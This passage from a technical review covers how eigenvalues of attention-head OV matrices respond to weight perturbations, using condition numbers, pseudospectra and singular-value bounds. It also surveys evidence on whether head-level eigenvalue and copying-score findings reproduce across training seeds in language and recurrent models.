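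Most other changes of this size have little effect, because the effect depends on a change's direction as much as its size. Raising the upper-right entry from 100 to 100.01 leaves both eigenvalues unchanged, and adding 0.01 to a diagonal entry moves one eigenvalue by 0.01.

### The first-order formula

For small changes, a short calculation shows which directions matter. Suppose M has an eigenvalue λ with right eigenvector x and left eigenvector y, and M changes to M + E. The eigenvalue shifts by some δλ and the eigenvector by some δx, so that

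(M + E)(x + δx) = (λ + δλ)(x + δx)

Subtracting Mx = λx and dropping products of two small terms leaves Mδx + Ex = λδx + δλx. Multiplying from the left by y\* makes the two δx terms cancel, because y\*M = λy\*. What is left is

δλ ≈ y\*Ex / (y\*x)

Greenbaum, Li and Overton (2019) give two proofs in *First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors*. Both require λ to be a simple (non-repeated) eigenvalue, which guarantees that y\*x is not zero.

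If x and y have length 1, then |y\*Ex| is at most ‖E‖, so to first order the eigenvalue moves by at most ‖E‖/|y\*x|. The factor 1/|y\*x| is the eigenvalue condition number. It equals 1 for a normal matrix, whose left and right eigenvectors coincide, and it grows as the angle between them approaches 90 degrees. In A, the right eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 is (1, 0) and the left one is (1, −100). They are 89.4 degrees apart, so the condition number is 100. The other eigenvalue has the same condition number. The earlier matrix with rows (4, −2) and (3, −1) has the same eigenvalues as A, but their condition numbers are only about 5.

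The formula also explains why the eigenvalues are most sensitive to changes in the lower-left entry. *Squared eigenvalue condition numbers and eigenvector correlations from the single ring theorem* (2016) notes that, among changes of a given size, the one that moves an eigenvalue most is a multiple of the rank-one matrix yx\*, where y and x are the left and right eigenvectors. For the eigenvalue 1 of A, that matrix has rows (1, 0) and (−100, 0), so its lower-left entry is by far the largest.

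At c = −0.0001, the formula predicts that the eigenvalue 1 moves to 1.01, and the exact value is 1.0101. At c = −0.01, it wrongly predicts that the two eigenvalues swap places. They actually meet at 1.5 when c reaches −0.0025, then become complex. Since complex eigenvalues come in pairs, a real eigenvalue can become complex only by meeting another real one. Whether a copying head keeps its real eigenvalues therefore depends on the distance between neighbouring eigenvalues as well as on their condition numbers.

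### Bounds for changes of any size

The Bauer–Fike theorem holds for a change E of any size. Suppose M has a full set of eigenvectors, and let V be the matrix with these as its columns. Then M = VΛV⁻¹, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Every eigenvalue of M + E lies within κ(V)‖E‖ of some eigenvalue of M, where κ(V) = ‖V‖‖V⁻¹‖.

To prove this, let (M + E)x = μx and z = V⁻¹x. Then (Λ − μI)z = −V⁻¹EVz. Since Λ is diagonal, the left side has length at least ‖z‖ times the distance from μ to the nearest eigenvalue of M. The right side has length at most κ(V)‖E‖‖z‖, so that distance is at most κ(V)‖E‖.

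For a normal matrix, V can have orthogonal columns of length 1, so κ(V) = 1 and every new eigenvalue is within ‖E‖ of an original one. With eigenvectors of length 1, A has κ(V) ≈ 200, so a change of 0.01 gives a bound of 2, twice the actual distance of 1 in the example. The bound can be much looser for larger matrices, because one pair of nearly parallel eigenvectors makes κ(V) large, and the same κ(V) applies to every eigenvalue, including those that are quite stable.

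Ghosh (2026), in *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, tracked κ(V) of the matrix for one optimizer step while training a network of 241 parameters. It mostly stayed between 10 and 30 once training had settled, and ranged from 50 to 500 during an earlier phase in which the loss repeatedly spiked. These values do not measure κ(V) for a layer's weights.

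The theorem gives no bound when M lacks a full set of eigenvectors. The standard example is a Jordan block, an n-by-n matrix with ones just above (or just below) the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. All its eigenvalues are zero, and they share a single eigenvector. If the corner entry furthest from the ones changes from 0 to ε, the eigenvalues become the n-th roots of ε, which all have magnitude ε^(1/n). *Neural-Guided Domain Restriction to Accelerate Pseudospectra Computation for Structured Non-normal Banded Matrices* (Punia, Kumar and Lal, 2026) shows a 32-by-32 block in which changing one entry to 0.01 moves the eigenvalues from zero to a circle of radius 0.87. In a 64-by-64 block, a change of 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, moves them to a circle of radius 0.56.

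A trained matrix is very unlikely to be an exact Jordan block, but it can be close to one, and A shows the same square-root behaviour near c = −0.0025, where its eigenvalues meet. The eigenvalues become this sensitive because their eigenvectors merge, and repeated eigenvalues alone don't have this effect. For example, the identity matrix's eigenvalues are all equal, but a change of size ε moves them by at most ε because the matrix is normal.

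### Pseudospectra

A number z is an eigenvalue of a matrix M if M − zI is singular, where I is the identity matrix. The ε-pseudospectrum of M also includes every z for which M − zI is nearly singular, meaning that some change to M smaller than ε would make z an eigenvalue. The University of Oxford's *Pseudospectra Introduction* recommends using pseudospectra for matrices without orthogonal eigenvectors, because their eigenvalues alone can be misleading.

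One can compute the pseudospectrum without trying out any changes to M. A number z is an eigenvalue of M + E exactly when zI − M − E is singular, and the size of the smallest change that makes a matrix singular is the matrix's smallest singular value. So z belongs to the pseudospectrum when the smallest singular value of zI − M is below ε. Embree (2017) shows that a rank-one change is always enough, because it can remove the smallest term from the singular value decomposition of zI − M.

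For a normal matrix, the pseudospectrum consists of discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues. A normal matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 2 has two separate discs at ε = 0.01. For A at the same ε, the pseudospectrum is a single region that runs from about 0.38 to 2.62 along the real line and reaches 0.87 above and below it at 1.5. The pair 1.5 ± 0.87i from the table lies on the edge of this region. By the Bauer–Fike theorem, as given in a theorem sheet from the University of Oxford, the pseudospectrum never extends further than κ(V)ε from the eigenvalues.

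The pseudospectrum gives a direct test for claims about the signs of eigenvalues' real parts. If the pseudospectrum for an ε slightly larger than ‖E‖ lies entirely to the right of the imaginary axis, every eigenvalue keeps a positive real part. For A, this condition holds at ε = 0.01 but fails just above 0.02, where the pseudospectrum reaches zero. The test is conservative because the pseudospectrum includes the effects of complex changes in the worst possible direction, while a network's weights change by real numbers and usually in some other direction.

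The standard method for computing the pseudospectrum of a matrix A finds the smallest singular value of zI − A at every point z of a grid. According to Punia and colleagues, a grid of 10,000 points takes on the order of 10⁹ operations for a 64-by-64 matrix, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. An attention head's OV matrix may be 768 by 768, but if the head dimension is 64, the matrix reads from at most 64 directions and writes to at most 64. Using an orthonormal basis for all these directions reduces it to at most 128 by 128. The smaller matrix has the same pseudospectrum outside a disc of radius ε around zero.

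### Why singular values are steadier

By Weyl's bound, adding E to any matrix, normal or not, changes each singular value by at most ‖E‖. In the example, the change of −0.01 raises the smaller singular value from 0.020 to 0.030, the most the bound allows, and hardly changes the larger one.

The bound holds because the singular values of a matrix M are also eigenvalues of a larger Hermitian matrix (one equal to its own conjugate transpose). This larger matrix has M and its conjugate transpose in the off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are the singular values of M and their negatives, plus zeros if M is not square. Hermitian matrices are normal, and their eigenvalues, listed in order, shift by at most the norm of a Hermitian change. *Eigenvalue stability of Hermitian and normal matrices* (Parusiński and Rainer, 2026) starts from this property, studies the stability of eigenvalues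 in families of such matrices, and derives the stability of singular values as an application.

Weyl's bound limits how much a singular value can change in absolute terms, but not in relative terms. The smaller singular value of A rose by half, so a statistic that depends on the logarithms or ratios of small singular values can still change a lot. Singular values also can't substitute for eigenvalues, despite being steady, because M and −M have the same singular values even though one may copy tokens where the other suppresses them.

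### Traces, cluster averages and subspaces

The trace of A stayed at 3 in every row of the table, even as the two eigenvalues became equal, turned complex or changed sign. Adding E to a matrix changes its trace by exactly the trace of E, however non-normal the matrix is. For an n-by-n matrix, the trace of E is at most n‖E‖ in absolute value, so the average eigenvalue shifts by at most ‖E‖.

The average of only some eigenvalues can be almost as steady if they are well separated from the rest. Greenbaum and colleagues recommend studying such a cluster as a whole to avoid the complications that arise when its eigenvalues split apart. The directions associated with the cluster form an invariant subspace, a set of vectors that the matrix maps back into the same set.

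The users' guide to LAPACK, a widely used library for matrix computations, gives a bound on how far a change E to a matrix can move a single eigenvalue or the average of a cluster of eigenvalues. Either moves by at most 2‖E‖/s, where s is the reciprocal of a condition number for that eigenvalue or cluster. The bound holds when the square root of the sum of E's squared entries is smaller than s·sep/4. The quantity sep measures the separation from the other eigenvalues, and it shrinks when the matrix is strongly non-normal.

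For either eigenvalue of A, s is 0.01 and sep is 1, so the guarantee covers changes up to 0.0025, exactly the size at which the two eigenvalues can meet. If we add a third dimension that does not interact with A and has eigenvalue 10, we can treat the eigenvalues 1 and 2 as a cluster with s = 1 and sep ≈ 0.71. The guarantee for their average then covers changes up to about 0.18, roughly 70 times as large as the change that can turn the two eigenvalues complex.

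Eigenvectors can change a lot even when eigenvalues barely move. Suppose a diagonal matrix has entries 1, 1.001 and 5, and the two entries that connect the first two coordinates change from 0 to 0.001. The matrix stays symmetric, and no eigenvalue moves by more than 0.0007. But the first two eigenvectors rotate by about 32 degrees, because the change is as large as the gap between their eigenvalues. The plane they span does not move. If a head copied everything within that plane, it would still do so after the change, but a claim that one particular eigenvector encodes the difference between singular and plural words would no longer hold.

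### The copying score

The numerator of the copying score is steady because it is the trace. The denominator, the sum of the eigenvalue magnitudes, can still change, because magnitudes do not cancel when eigenvalues move apart. In the change to −0.01, the numerator stays at 3 while the denominator grows from 3 to 3.46, so the score falls to 0.87.

Still, the score is steadier than the eigenvalues. In the table it stays at 1 for every c from −0.0025 to 0.02, while the eigenvalues go from a double 1.5 to 3 and 0. It falls only after two eigenvalues have met and turned complex, or after one has crossed zero. Because 1 is the maximum, noise can lower a perfect score but not raise it, so it can make a copying head look less like one.

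Singular values limit how far the score can fall. Another inequality due to Weyl says that the sum of the eigenvalue magnitudes is at most the sum of the singular values. The absolute value of the copying score is therefore at least |trace| divided by the sum of the singular values, and both change little when the weights change slightly. For the matrix with rows (4, −2) and (3, −1), this lower limit is 3/5.83, or 0.51. A small change can make its score fall from 1, but not much below 0.51. For A the limit is only 0.03, which is too low to be useful. The limit takes little compute and would show which of a model's high scores can't fall far after a small weight change.

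### Worst-case and typical changes

The bounds so far assume that the weight change is in the direction that moves the eigenvalue most. There is no obvious reason for rounding errors to be in that direction, but fine-tuning updates might be, since gradients are not random.

Suppose the entries of E are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. To first order, the typical (root-mean-square) shift of an eigenvalue is then s times its condition number. For an n-by-n matrix, the norm of such an E is about 2s√n, so a change of the same norm in the worst direction would move the eigenvalue about 2√n times as far, or 16 times for n = 64 and 55 times for n = 768. A 2-by-2 matrix like A can change in so few directions that a random change moves an eigenvalue nearly as far as the worst change of the same norm.

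Turning this into an actual shift requires the condition numbers, for which random matrices provide a benchmark. A Ginibre matrix has independent Gaussian entries. When their variance is 1/N, the eigenvalues of an N-by-N Ginibre matrix fill the unit disc evenly as N grows. *The distribution of overlaps between eigenvectors of Ginibre matrices* (Bourgade and Dubach, 2018) shows that, when the entries are complex, the squared condition number of an eigenvalue at z, away from the edge of the disc, averages N(1 − |z|²). An eigenvalue near the centre therefore has a condition number of around 8 if N = 64, and around 28 if N = 768. Very stable eigenvalues are extremely rare in the interior of the disc, so nearly all the eigenvalues of a purely random matrix are more sensitive than those of a normal matrix.

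Despite these condition numbers, random noise moves the eigenvalues of a random matrix only moderately. The typical shift is s√N√(1 − |z|²), at most half of ‖E‖. A worst-case change of the same norm would move an eigenvalue near the centre by about √N times ‖E‖ to first order. Bourgade and Dubach also let all the entries of the matrix drift randomly over time and proved that the eigenvalues spread out like diffusing particles, at a rate that agrees with the typical shift. Their result covers noise large enough to carry an eigenvalue past many of its neighbours, where the first-order formula alone is not guaranteed to be accurate.

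Condition numbers in complex Ginibre matrices have a heavy-tailed distribution. By their limiting distribution, about 1 in 20,000 eigenvalues has a condition number more than ten times the root-mean-square value for its position. Weights are real numbers, and real matrices behave differently on and near the real axis, which is the region that matters most for copying. Würfel, Crumpton and Fyodorov (2023), in *Mean left-right eigenvector self-overlap in the real Ginibre ensemble*, found that the average squared condition numbers of complex eigenvalues match those of complex Ginibre matrices except close to the real axis, where they differ considerably. For exactly real eigenvalues, *On statistics of bi-orthogonal eigenvectors in real and complex Ginibre ensembles* (2017) gives a formula for the full distribution, which has such a heavy tail that the squared condition number has no finite average.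 The formula implies that about 1 in 200 real eigenvalues near zero has a condition number above 10√N, a hundred times the proportion near the centre of a complex matrix.

A strong copying head has mostly real eigenvalues, while a random 64-by-64 real matrix has only about six real ones. So the head is not a Ginibre matrix, and its eigenvalue condition numbers could be lower or higher than the benchmark. If the head is nearly symmetric, they will be close to 1. They need to be computed for each head, which requires only its left and right eigenvectors.

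### Low-rank OV matrices

An OV matrix W_OW_V with a head dimension of 64 and a residual stream dimension of 768 has at least 704 zero eigenvalues. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of the 64-by-64 core matrix C = W_VW_O, which multiplies the same factors in the opposite order. To see why, suppose W_OW_Vx = λx with λ ≠ 0. Multiplying both sides by W_V gives C(W_Vx) = λ(W_Vx), and W_Vx cannot be zero, because then λx would be zero too. The same argument works for the token-to-token version, whose core is W_VW_EW_UW_O.

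The core gives the right eigenvalues but not the right condition numbers. As explained earlier, the basis inside a head is arbitrary, so C could equally well be GCG⁻¹ for any invertible G. If C were the matrix A, then choosing G to multiply the second coordinate by 100 would give the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). The eigenvalues are still 1 and 2, but their condition numbers fall from 100 to 1.4. The condition number of λ in the full OV matrix does not depend on G. If u and w are the right and left eigenvectors of C, it is

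‖W_Ou‖ ‖W_Vᵀw‖ / (|λ| |w\*u|)

A head with a single dimension reads from one direction b and writes to another direction a, so its OV matrix is abᵀ and its only nonzero eigenvalue is the dot product bᵀa. The condition number of this eigenvalue is 1 divided by the absolute cosine of the angle between a and b. The eigenvalue is stable when the head writes back to the direction it reads from, and becomes less stable as a and b get closer to perpendicular, where the head mostly moves information to a new direction.

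What happens next depends on whether the change respects the factors. Fine-tuning and quantization normally alter W_V and W_O themselves. The new product still has rank 64 at most, so at least 704 eigenvalues stay exactly zero. To first order, changes δW_V and δW_O shift a nonzero eigenvalue by

δλ ≈ w\*(δW_V W_O + W_V δW_O)u / (w\*u)

This formula applies when the errors in both factors are known. Rounding acts on the stored weights in whatever basis training produced, so the likely size of this shift can depend on G, whereas the condition number of the OV matrix does not.

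A change to the multiplied-out OV matrix usually has full rank, so it moves the zero eigenvalues too. Suppose an idealized copying head has a symmetric OV matrix with 64 eigenvalues equal to 1 and 704 equal to 0. Adding independent noise of standard deviation 0.001 to every entry changes the matrix by a norm of about 0.055. The 64 large eigenvalues stay within about 0.01 of 1, and the trace changes by about 0.03. The 704 zeros spread over a disc of radius 0.027, as the eigenvalues of a Ginibre matrix do, and their magnitudes add up to about 12.5. This raises the denominator of the copying score from 64 to 76.5 and lowers the score from 1 to 0.84, although the head still copies almost perfectly. Changing only the factors and computing the score from the core avoids this artefact.

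The copying score is least reliable for heads that never read the directions they write to, like the previous-token head described earlier, whose OV matrix gives zero when applied twice. Suppose a one-dimensional head of this kind has a and b at right angles, each of length 2. Its singular value is 4 and all its eigenvalues are 0, so its score is undefined (0/0). Changing b by a vector of length 0.005 changes the OV matrix by 0.01 and can produce an eigenvalue of 0.01 or −0.01, for a score of 1 or −1. A full-rank change of the same size can produce eigenvalues of 0.2 and −0.2, by the square-root rule for a 2-by-2 Jordan block, for a score of 0. The noise therefore determines the score, even though it barely changes the head's behaviour. Comparing the sum of the eigenvalue magnitudes with the singular value reveals the problem, because the sum is at most a tenth as large in these examples.

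## Do eigenvalue findings about attention heads reproduce across seeds?

No study seems to have compared the eigenvalues of OV or QK matrices across ordinarily trained language models that differ only in seed. The nearest studies compare where heads attend, how varied their outputs are, or how removing them affects the model. All of these depend on the OV and QK matrices, but none of them determines the eigenvalues.

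### Three ways for seeds to agree

Suppose a researcher finds that head 3 in layer 5 of a network has a copying score of 0.9, then retrains the network from other seeds. The finding could recur in three ways, and each would support a different claim.

| What the other networks contain | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Head 3 in layer 5 scores about 0.9 again | This head copies in every such network, so a map of one network's heads applies to the others |
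| Some head scores about 0.9, perhaps in another layer | Such networks contain a copying head, but researchers must find it again in each one |
| The scores of all the heads have a similar distribution | Such networks devote a similar share of their heads to copying |

If two networks start from independent initial weights, we can at most expect a head in one to have a similar head in the same layer of the other, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Comparing heads by index makes more sense when the networks share their initial weights and differ only in the order of the training data, because each head then starts out the same in both.

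A network can contain a high-scoring head by chance. If 144 heads had scores drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability that at least one exceeded 0.95 would be about 97%. A better test selects heads by their behaviour before looking at their eigenvalues.

A measure from Olsson and colleagues could help compare induction heads across seeds. They multiplied a head's QK matrix by the OV matrix of each earlier head, with the embeddings on both sides, to get token-to-token matrices. They then summed these matrices, weighting each by how strongly the earlier head attends to the previous token, and took the trace. Because the sum covers all the earlier heads, a researcher could compute the trace for several seeds without matching those heads between networks. The trace depends on the arbitrary scale of the residual stream, so only its sign is safe to compare.

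Similar distributions across seeds are weak evidence unless they differ from those of random matrices. Li found that all the heads in two Pythia language models start training with QK matrices that look random by his spectral measures. Two seeds would therefore have quite similar distributions before either network had learned anything.

### Language models retrained from many seeds

Several groups have released sets of models that would allow a direct comparison.

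| Models | Sizes | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | five, from 14 to 410 million parameters | 10 per size |
| MultiBERTs | one (BERT-base) | 25 |
| Stanford GPT-2 models | two, 124 and 355 million parameters | 10 in total |
| GPT-like models of Bali and colleagues | 26 configurations, with 2 to 12 layers | 50 each for 24 configurations, 5 each for the other two |

The PolyPythias are the smaller Pythia models retrained with new initial weights and new data orders (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025, *PolyPythias*). Models of the same size trained from different seeds usually reached similar accuracy but did not always give the same answers. On two sets of science questions, agreement with the original run settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The eigenvalues of two such models could therefore differ simply because the models compute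 different functions.

Van der Wal and colleagues tracked some properties of the weights, including traces and singular values, but averaged them over all the weight matrices, which hides individual heads. They did not form the OV and QK products. They also rescaled each statistic to have the same spread across seeds before fitting a model of training phases. Their results can therefore reveal an unusual run, but not how much the weights of ordinary runs differ. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers with sudden spikes in the loss and poor final accuracy. A comparison of eigenvalues at that size should report these two runs separately, so that readers don't mistake the effects of failed training for normal variation.

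Besides the ordinary seeds, the suite has 160-million-parameter variants meant to separate the two sources of randomness. The "weight-seed" models should differ from the original Pythia-160M only in their initial weights, and the "data-seed" models only in data order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, examined the released checkpoints and found that the weight-seed models have the wrong initial weights. At step 0 they hold new random weights, as intended, but by step 1 these have been replaced by an exact copy of the original model's initial weights. The data order is also the original's, so the models differ at the start only in the optimizer's state, which carries a trace of a first gradient computed on the discarded weights. Comparing their eigenvalues with the original's therefore doesn't test the effect of new initial weights. The data-seed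 models do share the original's initial weights, but their data orders don't match the documentation. Tang and colleagues confirmed that ordinary seeds 1 to 3 have their own initial weights.

Retraining with the same seed can still produce a different network. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original initial weights, data order and software version, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. They measured how readily a preference for a particular animal passed from one network to another through training on number sequences. It passed between the original and the rerun only about as well as between networks with the same initial weights and different data orders. The weights of the faulty weight-seed models also ended up about as far from the original's as those of the data-seed models. A study of eigenvalues across seeds should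 therefore include reruns of a single seed, because part of any difference may come from tiny numerical discrepancies that grow during training.

### Attention patterns in retrained networks

Bali and colleagues made the largest comparison of heads across seeds, matching heads by their attention patterns. They scored each pair of heads by the cosine similarity of their attention weights on 100 prompts. For each head, they found the best score in the same layer of every other network with the same configuration, then averaged these scores. An average of 1 means that every other network has a head in that layer with the same attention pattern.

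In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In nearly all configurations, the least stable layer came after the most stable one, and in the 8- and 12-layer models it was near the middle. When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, the best match for most heads was still at about the same depth, although middle-layer heads often matched heads in neighbouring layers. These results support the claim that some head at a similar depth has a similar attention pattern, but much more strongly for early layers than for middle ones.

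The size of the dip is hard to interpret, though. Heads in the early and late layers also resembled the other heads in their layer, while middle-layer heads were the most distinctive. In a layer of near-identical heads, almost any head is a good match, so part of the apparent stability could come from redundancy. Cosine similarity can also be high for heads that do different things. If two heads each put 80% of their attention on the first token and the other 20% on a single token that differs between them, their similarity is 0.94, although the 20% may matter most.

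When Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time, unstable heads in later layers tended to matter more to the network's predictions than those in earlier layers. The correlations within layers were small and noisy, but the trend with depth suggests that some important heads are hard to find again in another network.

Weight decay made attention heads more reproducible. The researchers trained each configuration with both Adam and AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient update. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the attention-only models, but the gains were small in shallow models with MLP blocks. Prediction quality hardly changed. Reproducibility therefore depends partly on the training method, and a finding about seeds under one optimizer may not hold under another.

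The proposed explanation is that growing weights make heads unstable. The paper reports that layers with larger query weights tend to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, though it ranged from −0.96 to −0.03. Two-layer models can't test this relationship, because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. The size of the query weights is also a poor measure of a head, since doubling them and halving the key weights leaves the QK matrix unchanged. The direct comparison of Adam with AdamW is better evidence.

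Nobody has tested whether weight decay also makes eigenvalues more reproducible. It plausibly would, because it shrinks parts of the weights that the network doesn't use. Without weight decay, eigenvalues that depend on those parts could still partly reflect the random initial weights.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, which fits the idea that networks can reach similar internal states through different heads. The researchers compared residual streams using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. This measure rightly ignores rotations of the stream, but its values are on a different scale from the cosine similarity of attention weights, so these numbers don't show how much more stable the stream is.

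We also can't infer a head's eigenvalues from its attention patterns. The QK matrix affects these patterns only through the head's inputs and the softmax, and the same head's OV matrix doesn't affect them at all, so two heads could have identical patterns while one copies tokens and the other suppresses them. The weights of all 1,210 networks in the study are public, and about half of the networks are attention-only models, the kind in which the copying score has been checked against behaviour. Comparing the OV eigenvalues of the matched heads would be a fair test, and it could be done without training new networks.

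### When a head appears and where

Across seeds, heads with the same behaviour can also develop at similar times in training but in different positions. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which components of two models can correspond: function, position, time of development, relations to other components, and configuration, such as a structure in the weights. Eigenvalue findings concern configuration. Trott tested timing and position, using heads that attend to the previous token.

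He ran nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes on English stories and recorded the strongest previous-token attention of any head at 16 points in training. The curves were almost the same for different seeds of the same size, with an average correlation of 0.99. Strong previous-token attention usually appeared after about 1,000 training steps. The location of the strongest heads was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, for example, they appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

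The curves follow whichever head is strongest, so they can only support the claim that some head acquires the behaviour. They are also weak evidence about OV eigenvalues because, in Olah's account, these can all be zero in a previous-token head. Two seeds could have equally good previous-token heads whose small eigenvalues come mostly from noise.

### Six seeds with different heads for one task

A stricter question is whether the same heads are responsible for a task across seeds. Xu (2026) tested this in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* by removing heads. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model with eight layers of 16 heads from six seeds on simple stories. Some stories contained a secret code that the model had to repeat later, and all six networks learned the task.

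The word "spectral" in the title does not refer to the eigenvalues of an OV or QK matrix. For each head, Xu recorded the output on 2,000 test sequences at the position where the network had to produce the code, before multiplication by the output weights. Each head has 32 dimensions, so this gives a 2,000-by-32 matrix of activations. If σᵢ are the singular values of this matrix and pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ², his statistic is

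PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

He calls it the participation ratio, although that name more often refers to 1/Σpᵢ². His measure equals 1 when all the outputs lie along one direction and 32 when they spread evenly over all the dimensions. In the network from seed 42, it rose from about 2 to more than 20 for four heads in the first layer (layer 0) as the network learned the task. These heads had begun to attend to the code wherever it appeared, so their outputs varied with it.

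This quantity differs considerably from an eigenvalue. Reversing the sign of all a head's outputs leaves it unchanged, so it can't distinguish copying from suppression. Unlike OV eigenvalues, it also depends on the arbitrary basis inside a head. If the outputs spread evenly over two perpendicular directions, the statistic is 2. Stretching the outputs tenfold along one of those directions and adjusting the output weights to compensate lowers it to about 1.06, even though the head writes exactly the same thing. A difference between seeds could therefore partly reflect the basis.

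Xu selected the heads whose statistic varied most during training, and each seed gave a different set. The selected heads were all in layer 0 in the network from seed 42, but in layers 5 to 7 in the other five networks. Some pairs of seeds shared head numbers, but this isn't evidence that the heads correspond, because head numbers are arbitrary when the initial weights are independent. The difference in layers is more informative because layers have a fixed order.

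He then removed heads from the networks of seeds 42 and 271 and measured how often they still produced the right code:

| Heads removed | Accuracy, seed 42 (step 4,000) | Accuracy, seed 271 (step 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.526 |
| The four selected for seed 42, in layer 0 | 0.151 | 0.251 |
| The four selected for seed 271, in layers 6 and 7 | 0.838 | 0.273 |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 0.844 | 0.518 |

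Removing the heads selected for seed 271 had no effect on the network from seed 42. Removing all 32 heads in the seed-42 network's last two layers only lowered its accuracy to 0.826. But removing the layer-0 heads selected for seed 42 damaged the seed-271 network at least as much as removing the heads selected for seed 271. This contradicts a figure caption in the paper, which says that another seed's heads have no effect.

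Xu concludes that both networks use the same four layer-0 heads and that seed 271 also uses later heads. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the control for seed 271 removed random heads from layers 6 and 7 rather than layer 0. Removing other layer-0 heads might have done just as much damage. The selection was also less clear-cut for seed 271, because the statistic varied by 9 to 11 for its selected heads, compared with 20 to 24 for seed 42. Xu says only that no layer-0 head in seed 271 exceeded 11, so the method may have missed some heads that mattered.

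Even so, the experiment is good evidence against assuming that a task stays in the same layers across seeds. A small group of heads retrieves the code in both networks with detailed results, but the claims that the heads in layer 0 do it alone and that the last two layers are irrelevant do not hold across seeds. The two networks also differed in accuracy on harder sequences with longer gaps, where seed 271 reached 0.66 and seed 42 only 0.33. If their eigenvalues differ too, that could reflect a real difference in mechanism.

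### Similar mixtures of heads

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds of a small language model using susceptibilities, which measure how a head responds to small shifts in the data. Plots of these responses had similar large-scale shapes in all four networks, which suggests that training produces a similar overall organisation across seeds. The study did not closely examine the differences between seeds or match individual heads across them.

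Xu also reports that 17–19% of heads have an identifiable specialised function in three language models of different sizes. This result comes from one training run per model, and the procedure nearly determined it, because he classified only the top 30 of 144 heads, or the top 80 of 384, so the share could not exceed 21%. A second method gave about 18% for two of the models, but between 5% and 27% for three larger ones. These figures don't measure how copying scores are distributed, so it is still unknown whether a retrained model would have a similar share of copying heads to the 10 out of 12 that Elhage and colleagues counted.

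### An OV matrix in a one-head model

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) comes closest to testing the weights themselves, though in a toy model. It trained small transformers with a single attention head to output the largest of several numbers. With only one head per model, there are no heads to match across seeds, and the token-to-token OV matrix can be compared entry by entry. In the paper's main model, attending to a number raised that number's own logit above all the others, except for numbers up to 5. Across all the training runs, the exceptions extended up to 6.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Copying in this sense, measured in the OV matrix, therefore reproduced across seeds.

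Even if a head behaves the same way across seeds, its eigenvalues may differ. For example, a head with a two-token vocabulary might have an OV matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). Attending to either token lowers its own logit by 1 and the other token's by 2, so the head favours the token it attends to. But the eigenvalues are −3 and 1, and the copying score is −0.5. Adding 3 to every entry gives rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), with eigenvalues 3 and 1 and a score of 1. Both matrices give the same probabilities because softmax ignores a constant added to all the logits.

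Two seeds of a full-sized model can differ in the same way, since adding one vector to the unembedding of every token shifts all the logits equally. This adds a rank-one matrix to the token-to-token OV matrix, which can change its eigenvalues without changing the model's predictions. Subtracting the mean from each column of the OV matrix removes the effect of the added vector. Both example matrices then become the matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and whose copying score is 1.

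## Do eigenvalues reproduce across seeds in recurrent, state-space and bilinear networks?

Researchers have compared seeds more directly in recurrent, state-space and bilinear networks than in attention heads. In recurrent networks, the eigenvalues that a task requires often reappear across seeds, but the number and type of other large eigenvalues vary. In bilinear image classifiers, the most important eigenvectors reappear across seeds, but no study seems to have compared the eigenvalues.

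### Why these networks are easier to compare

A recurrent network has no heads to match, and reordering its neurons leaves the eigenvalues of its weight matrix unchanged. The eigenvalues also have a fairly direct meaning, because they affect how long the state retains an input. This is clearest in state-space models, which process sequences with a linear update:

hₜ = Λhₜ₋₁ + Buₜ

These models have no activation function between steps, so they apply the same matrix Λ whatever the state is. Many of them use a diagonal Λ, which is a normal matrix with its eigenvalues on the diagonal.

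Each hidden neuron in a bilinear layer computes (w·x)(v·x), where w and v are rows of two weight matrices, so any weighted sum of the neurons has the form xᵀQx. Only the symmetric part of Q affects this sum, so researchers replace Q with the average of Q and its transpose. This symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and orthogonal eigenvectors, and Weyl's bound limits how far a small weight change can move each eigenvalue.

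Making Q symmetric also removes differences between seeds that have no effect on the output. Suppose two hidden neurons each compute x₁x₂, and the layer adds them. If both neurons read x₁ through W and x₂ through V, Q has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and both eigenvalues are 0. If the second neuron instead reads x₂ through W and x₁ through V, Q has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The output is 2x₁x₂ in both cases, and the symmetric part of Q is the same.

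None of this guarantees that two seeds will agree, because robustness to small weight changes doesn't imply reproducibility.

### Eigenvalues that a recurrent task requires

The largest comparison of recurrent networks is still *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). For it, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, with 30 seeds for each of 96 configurations. The configurations combined four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight regularization. One architecture was the plain recurrent network described earlier. The other three, which included the widely used LSTM and GRU, have gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step.

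As in their study of sentiment networks, the researchers computed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at fixed points, which are states that barely change under a constant input.

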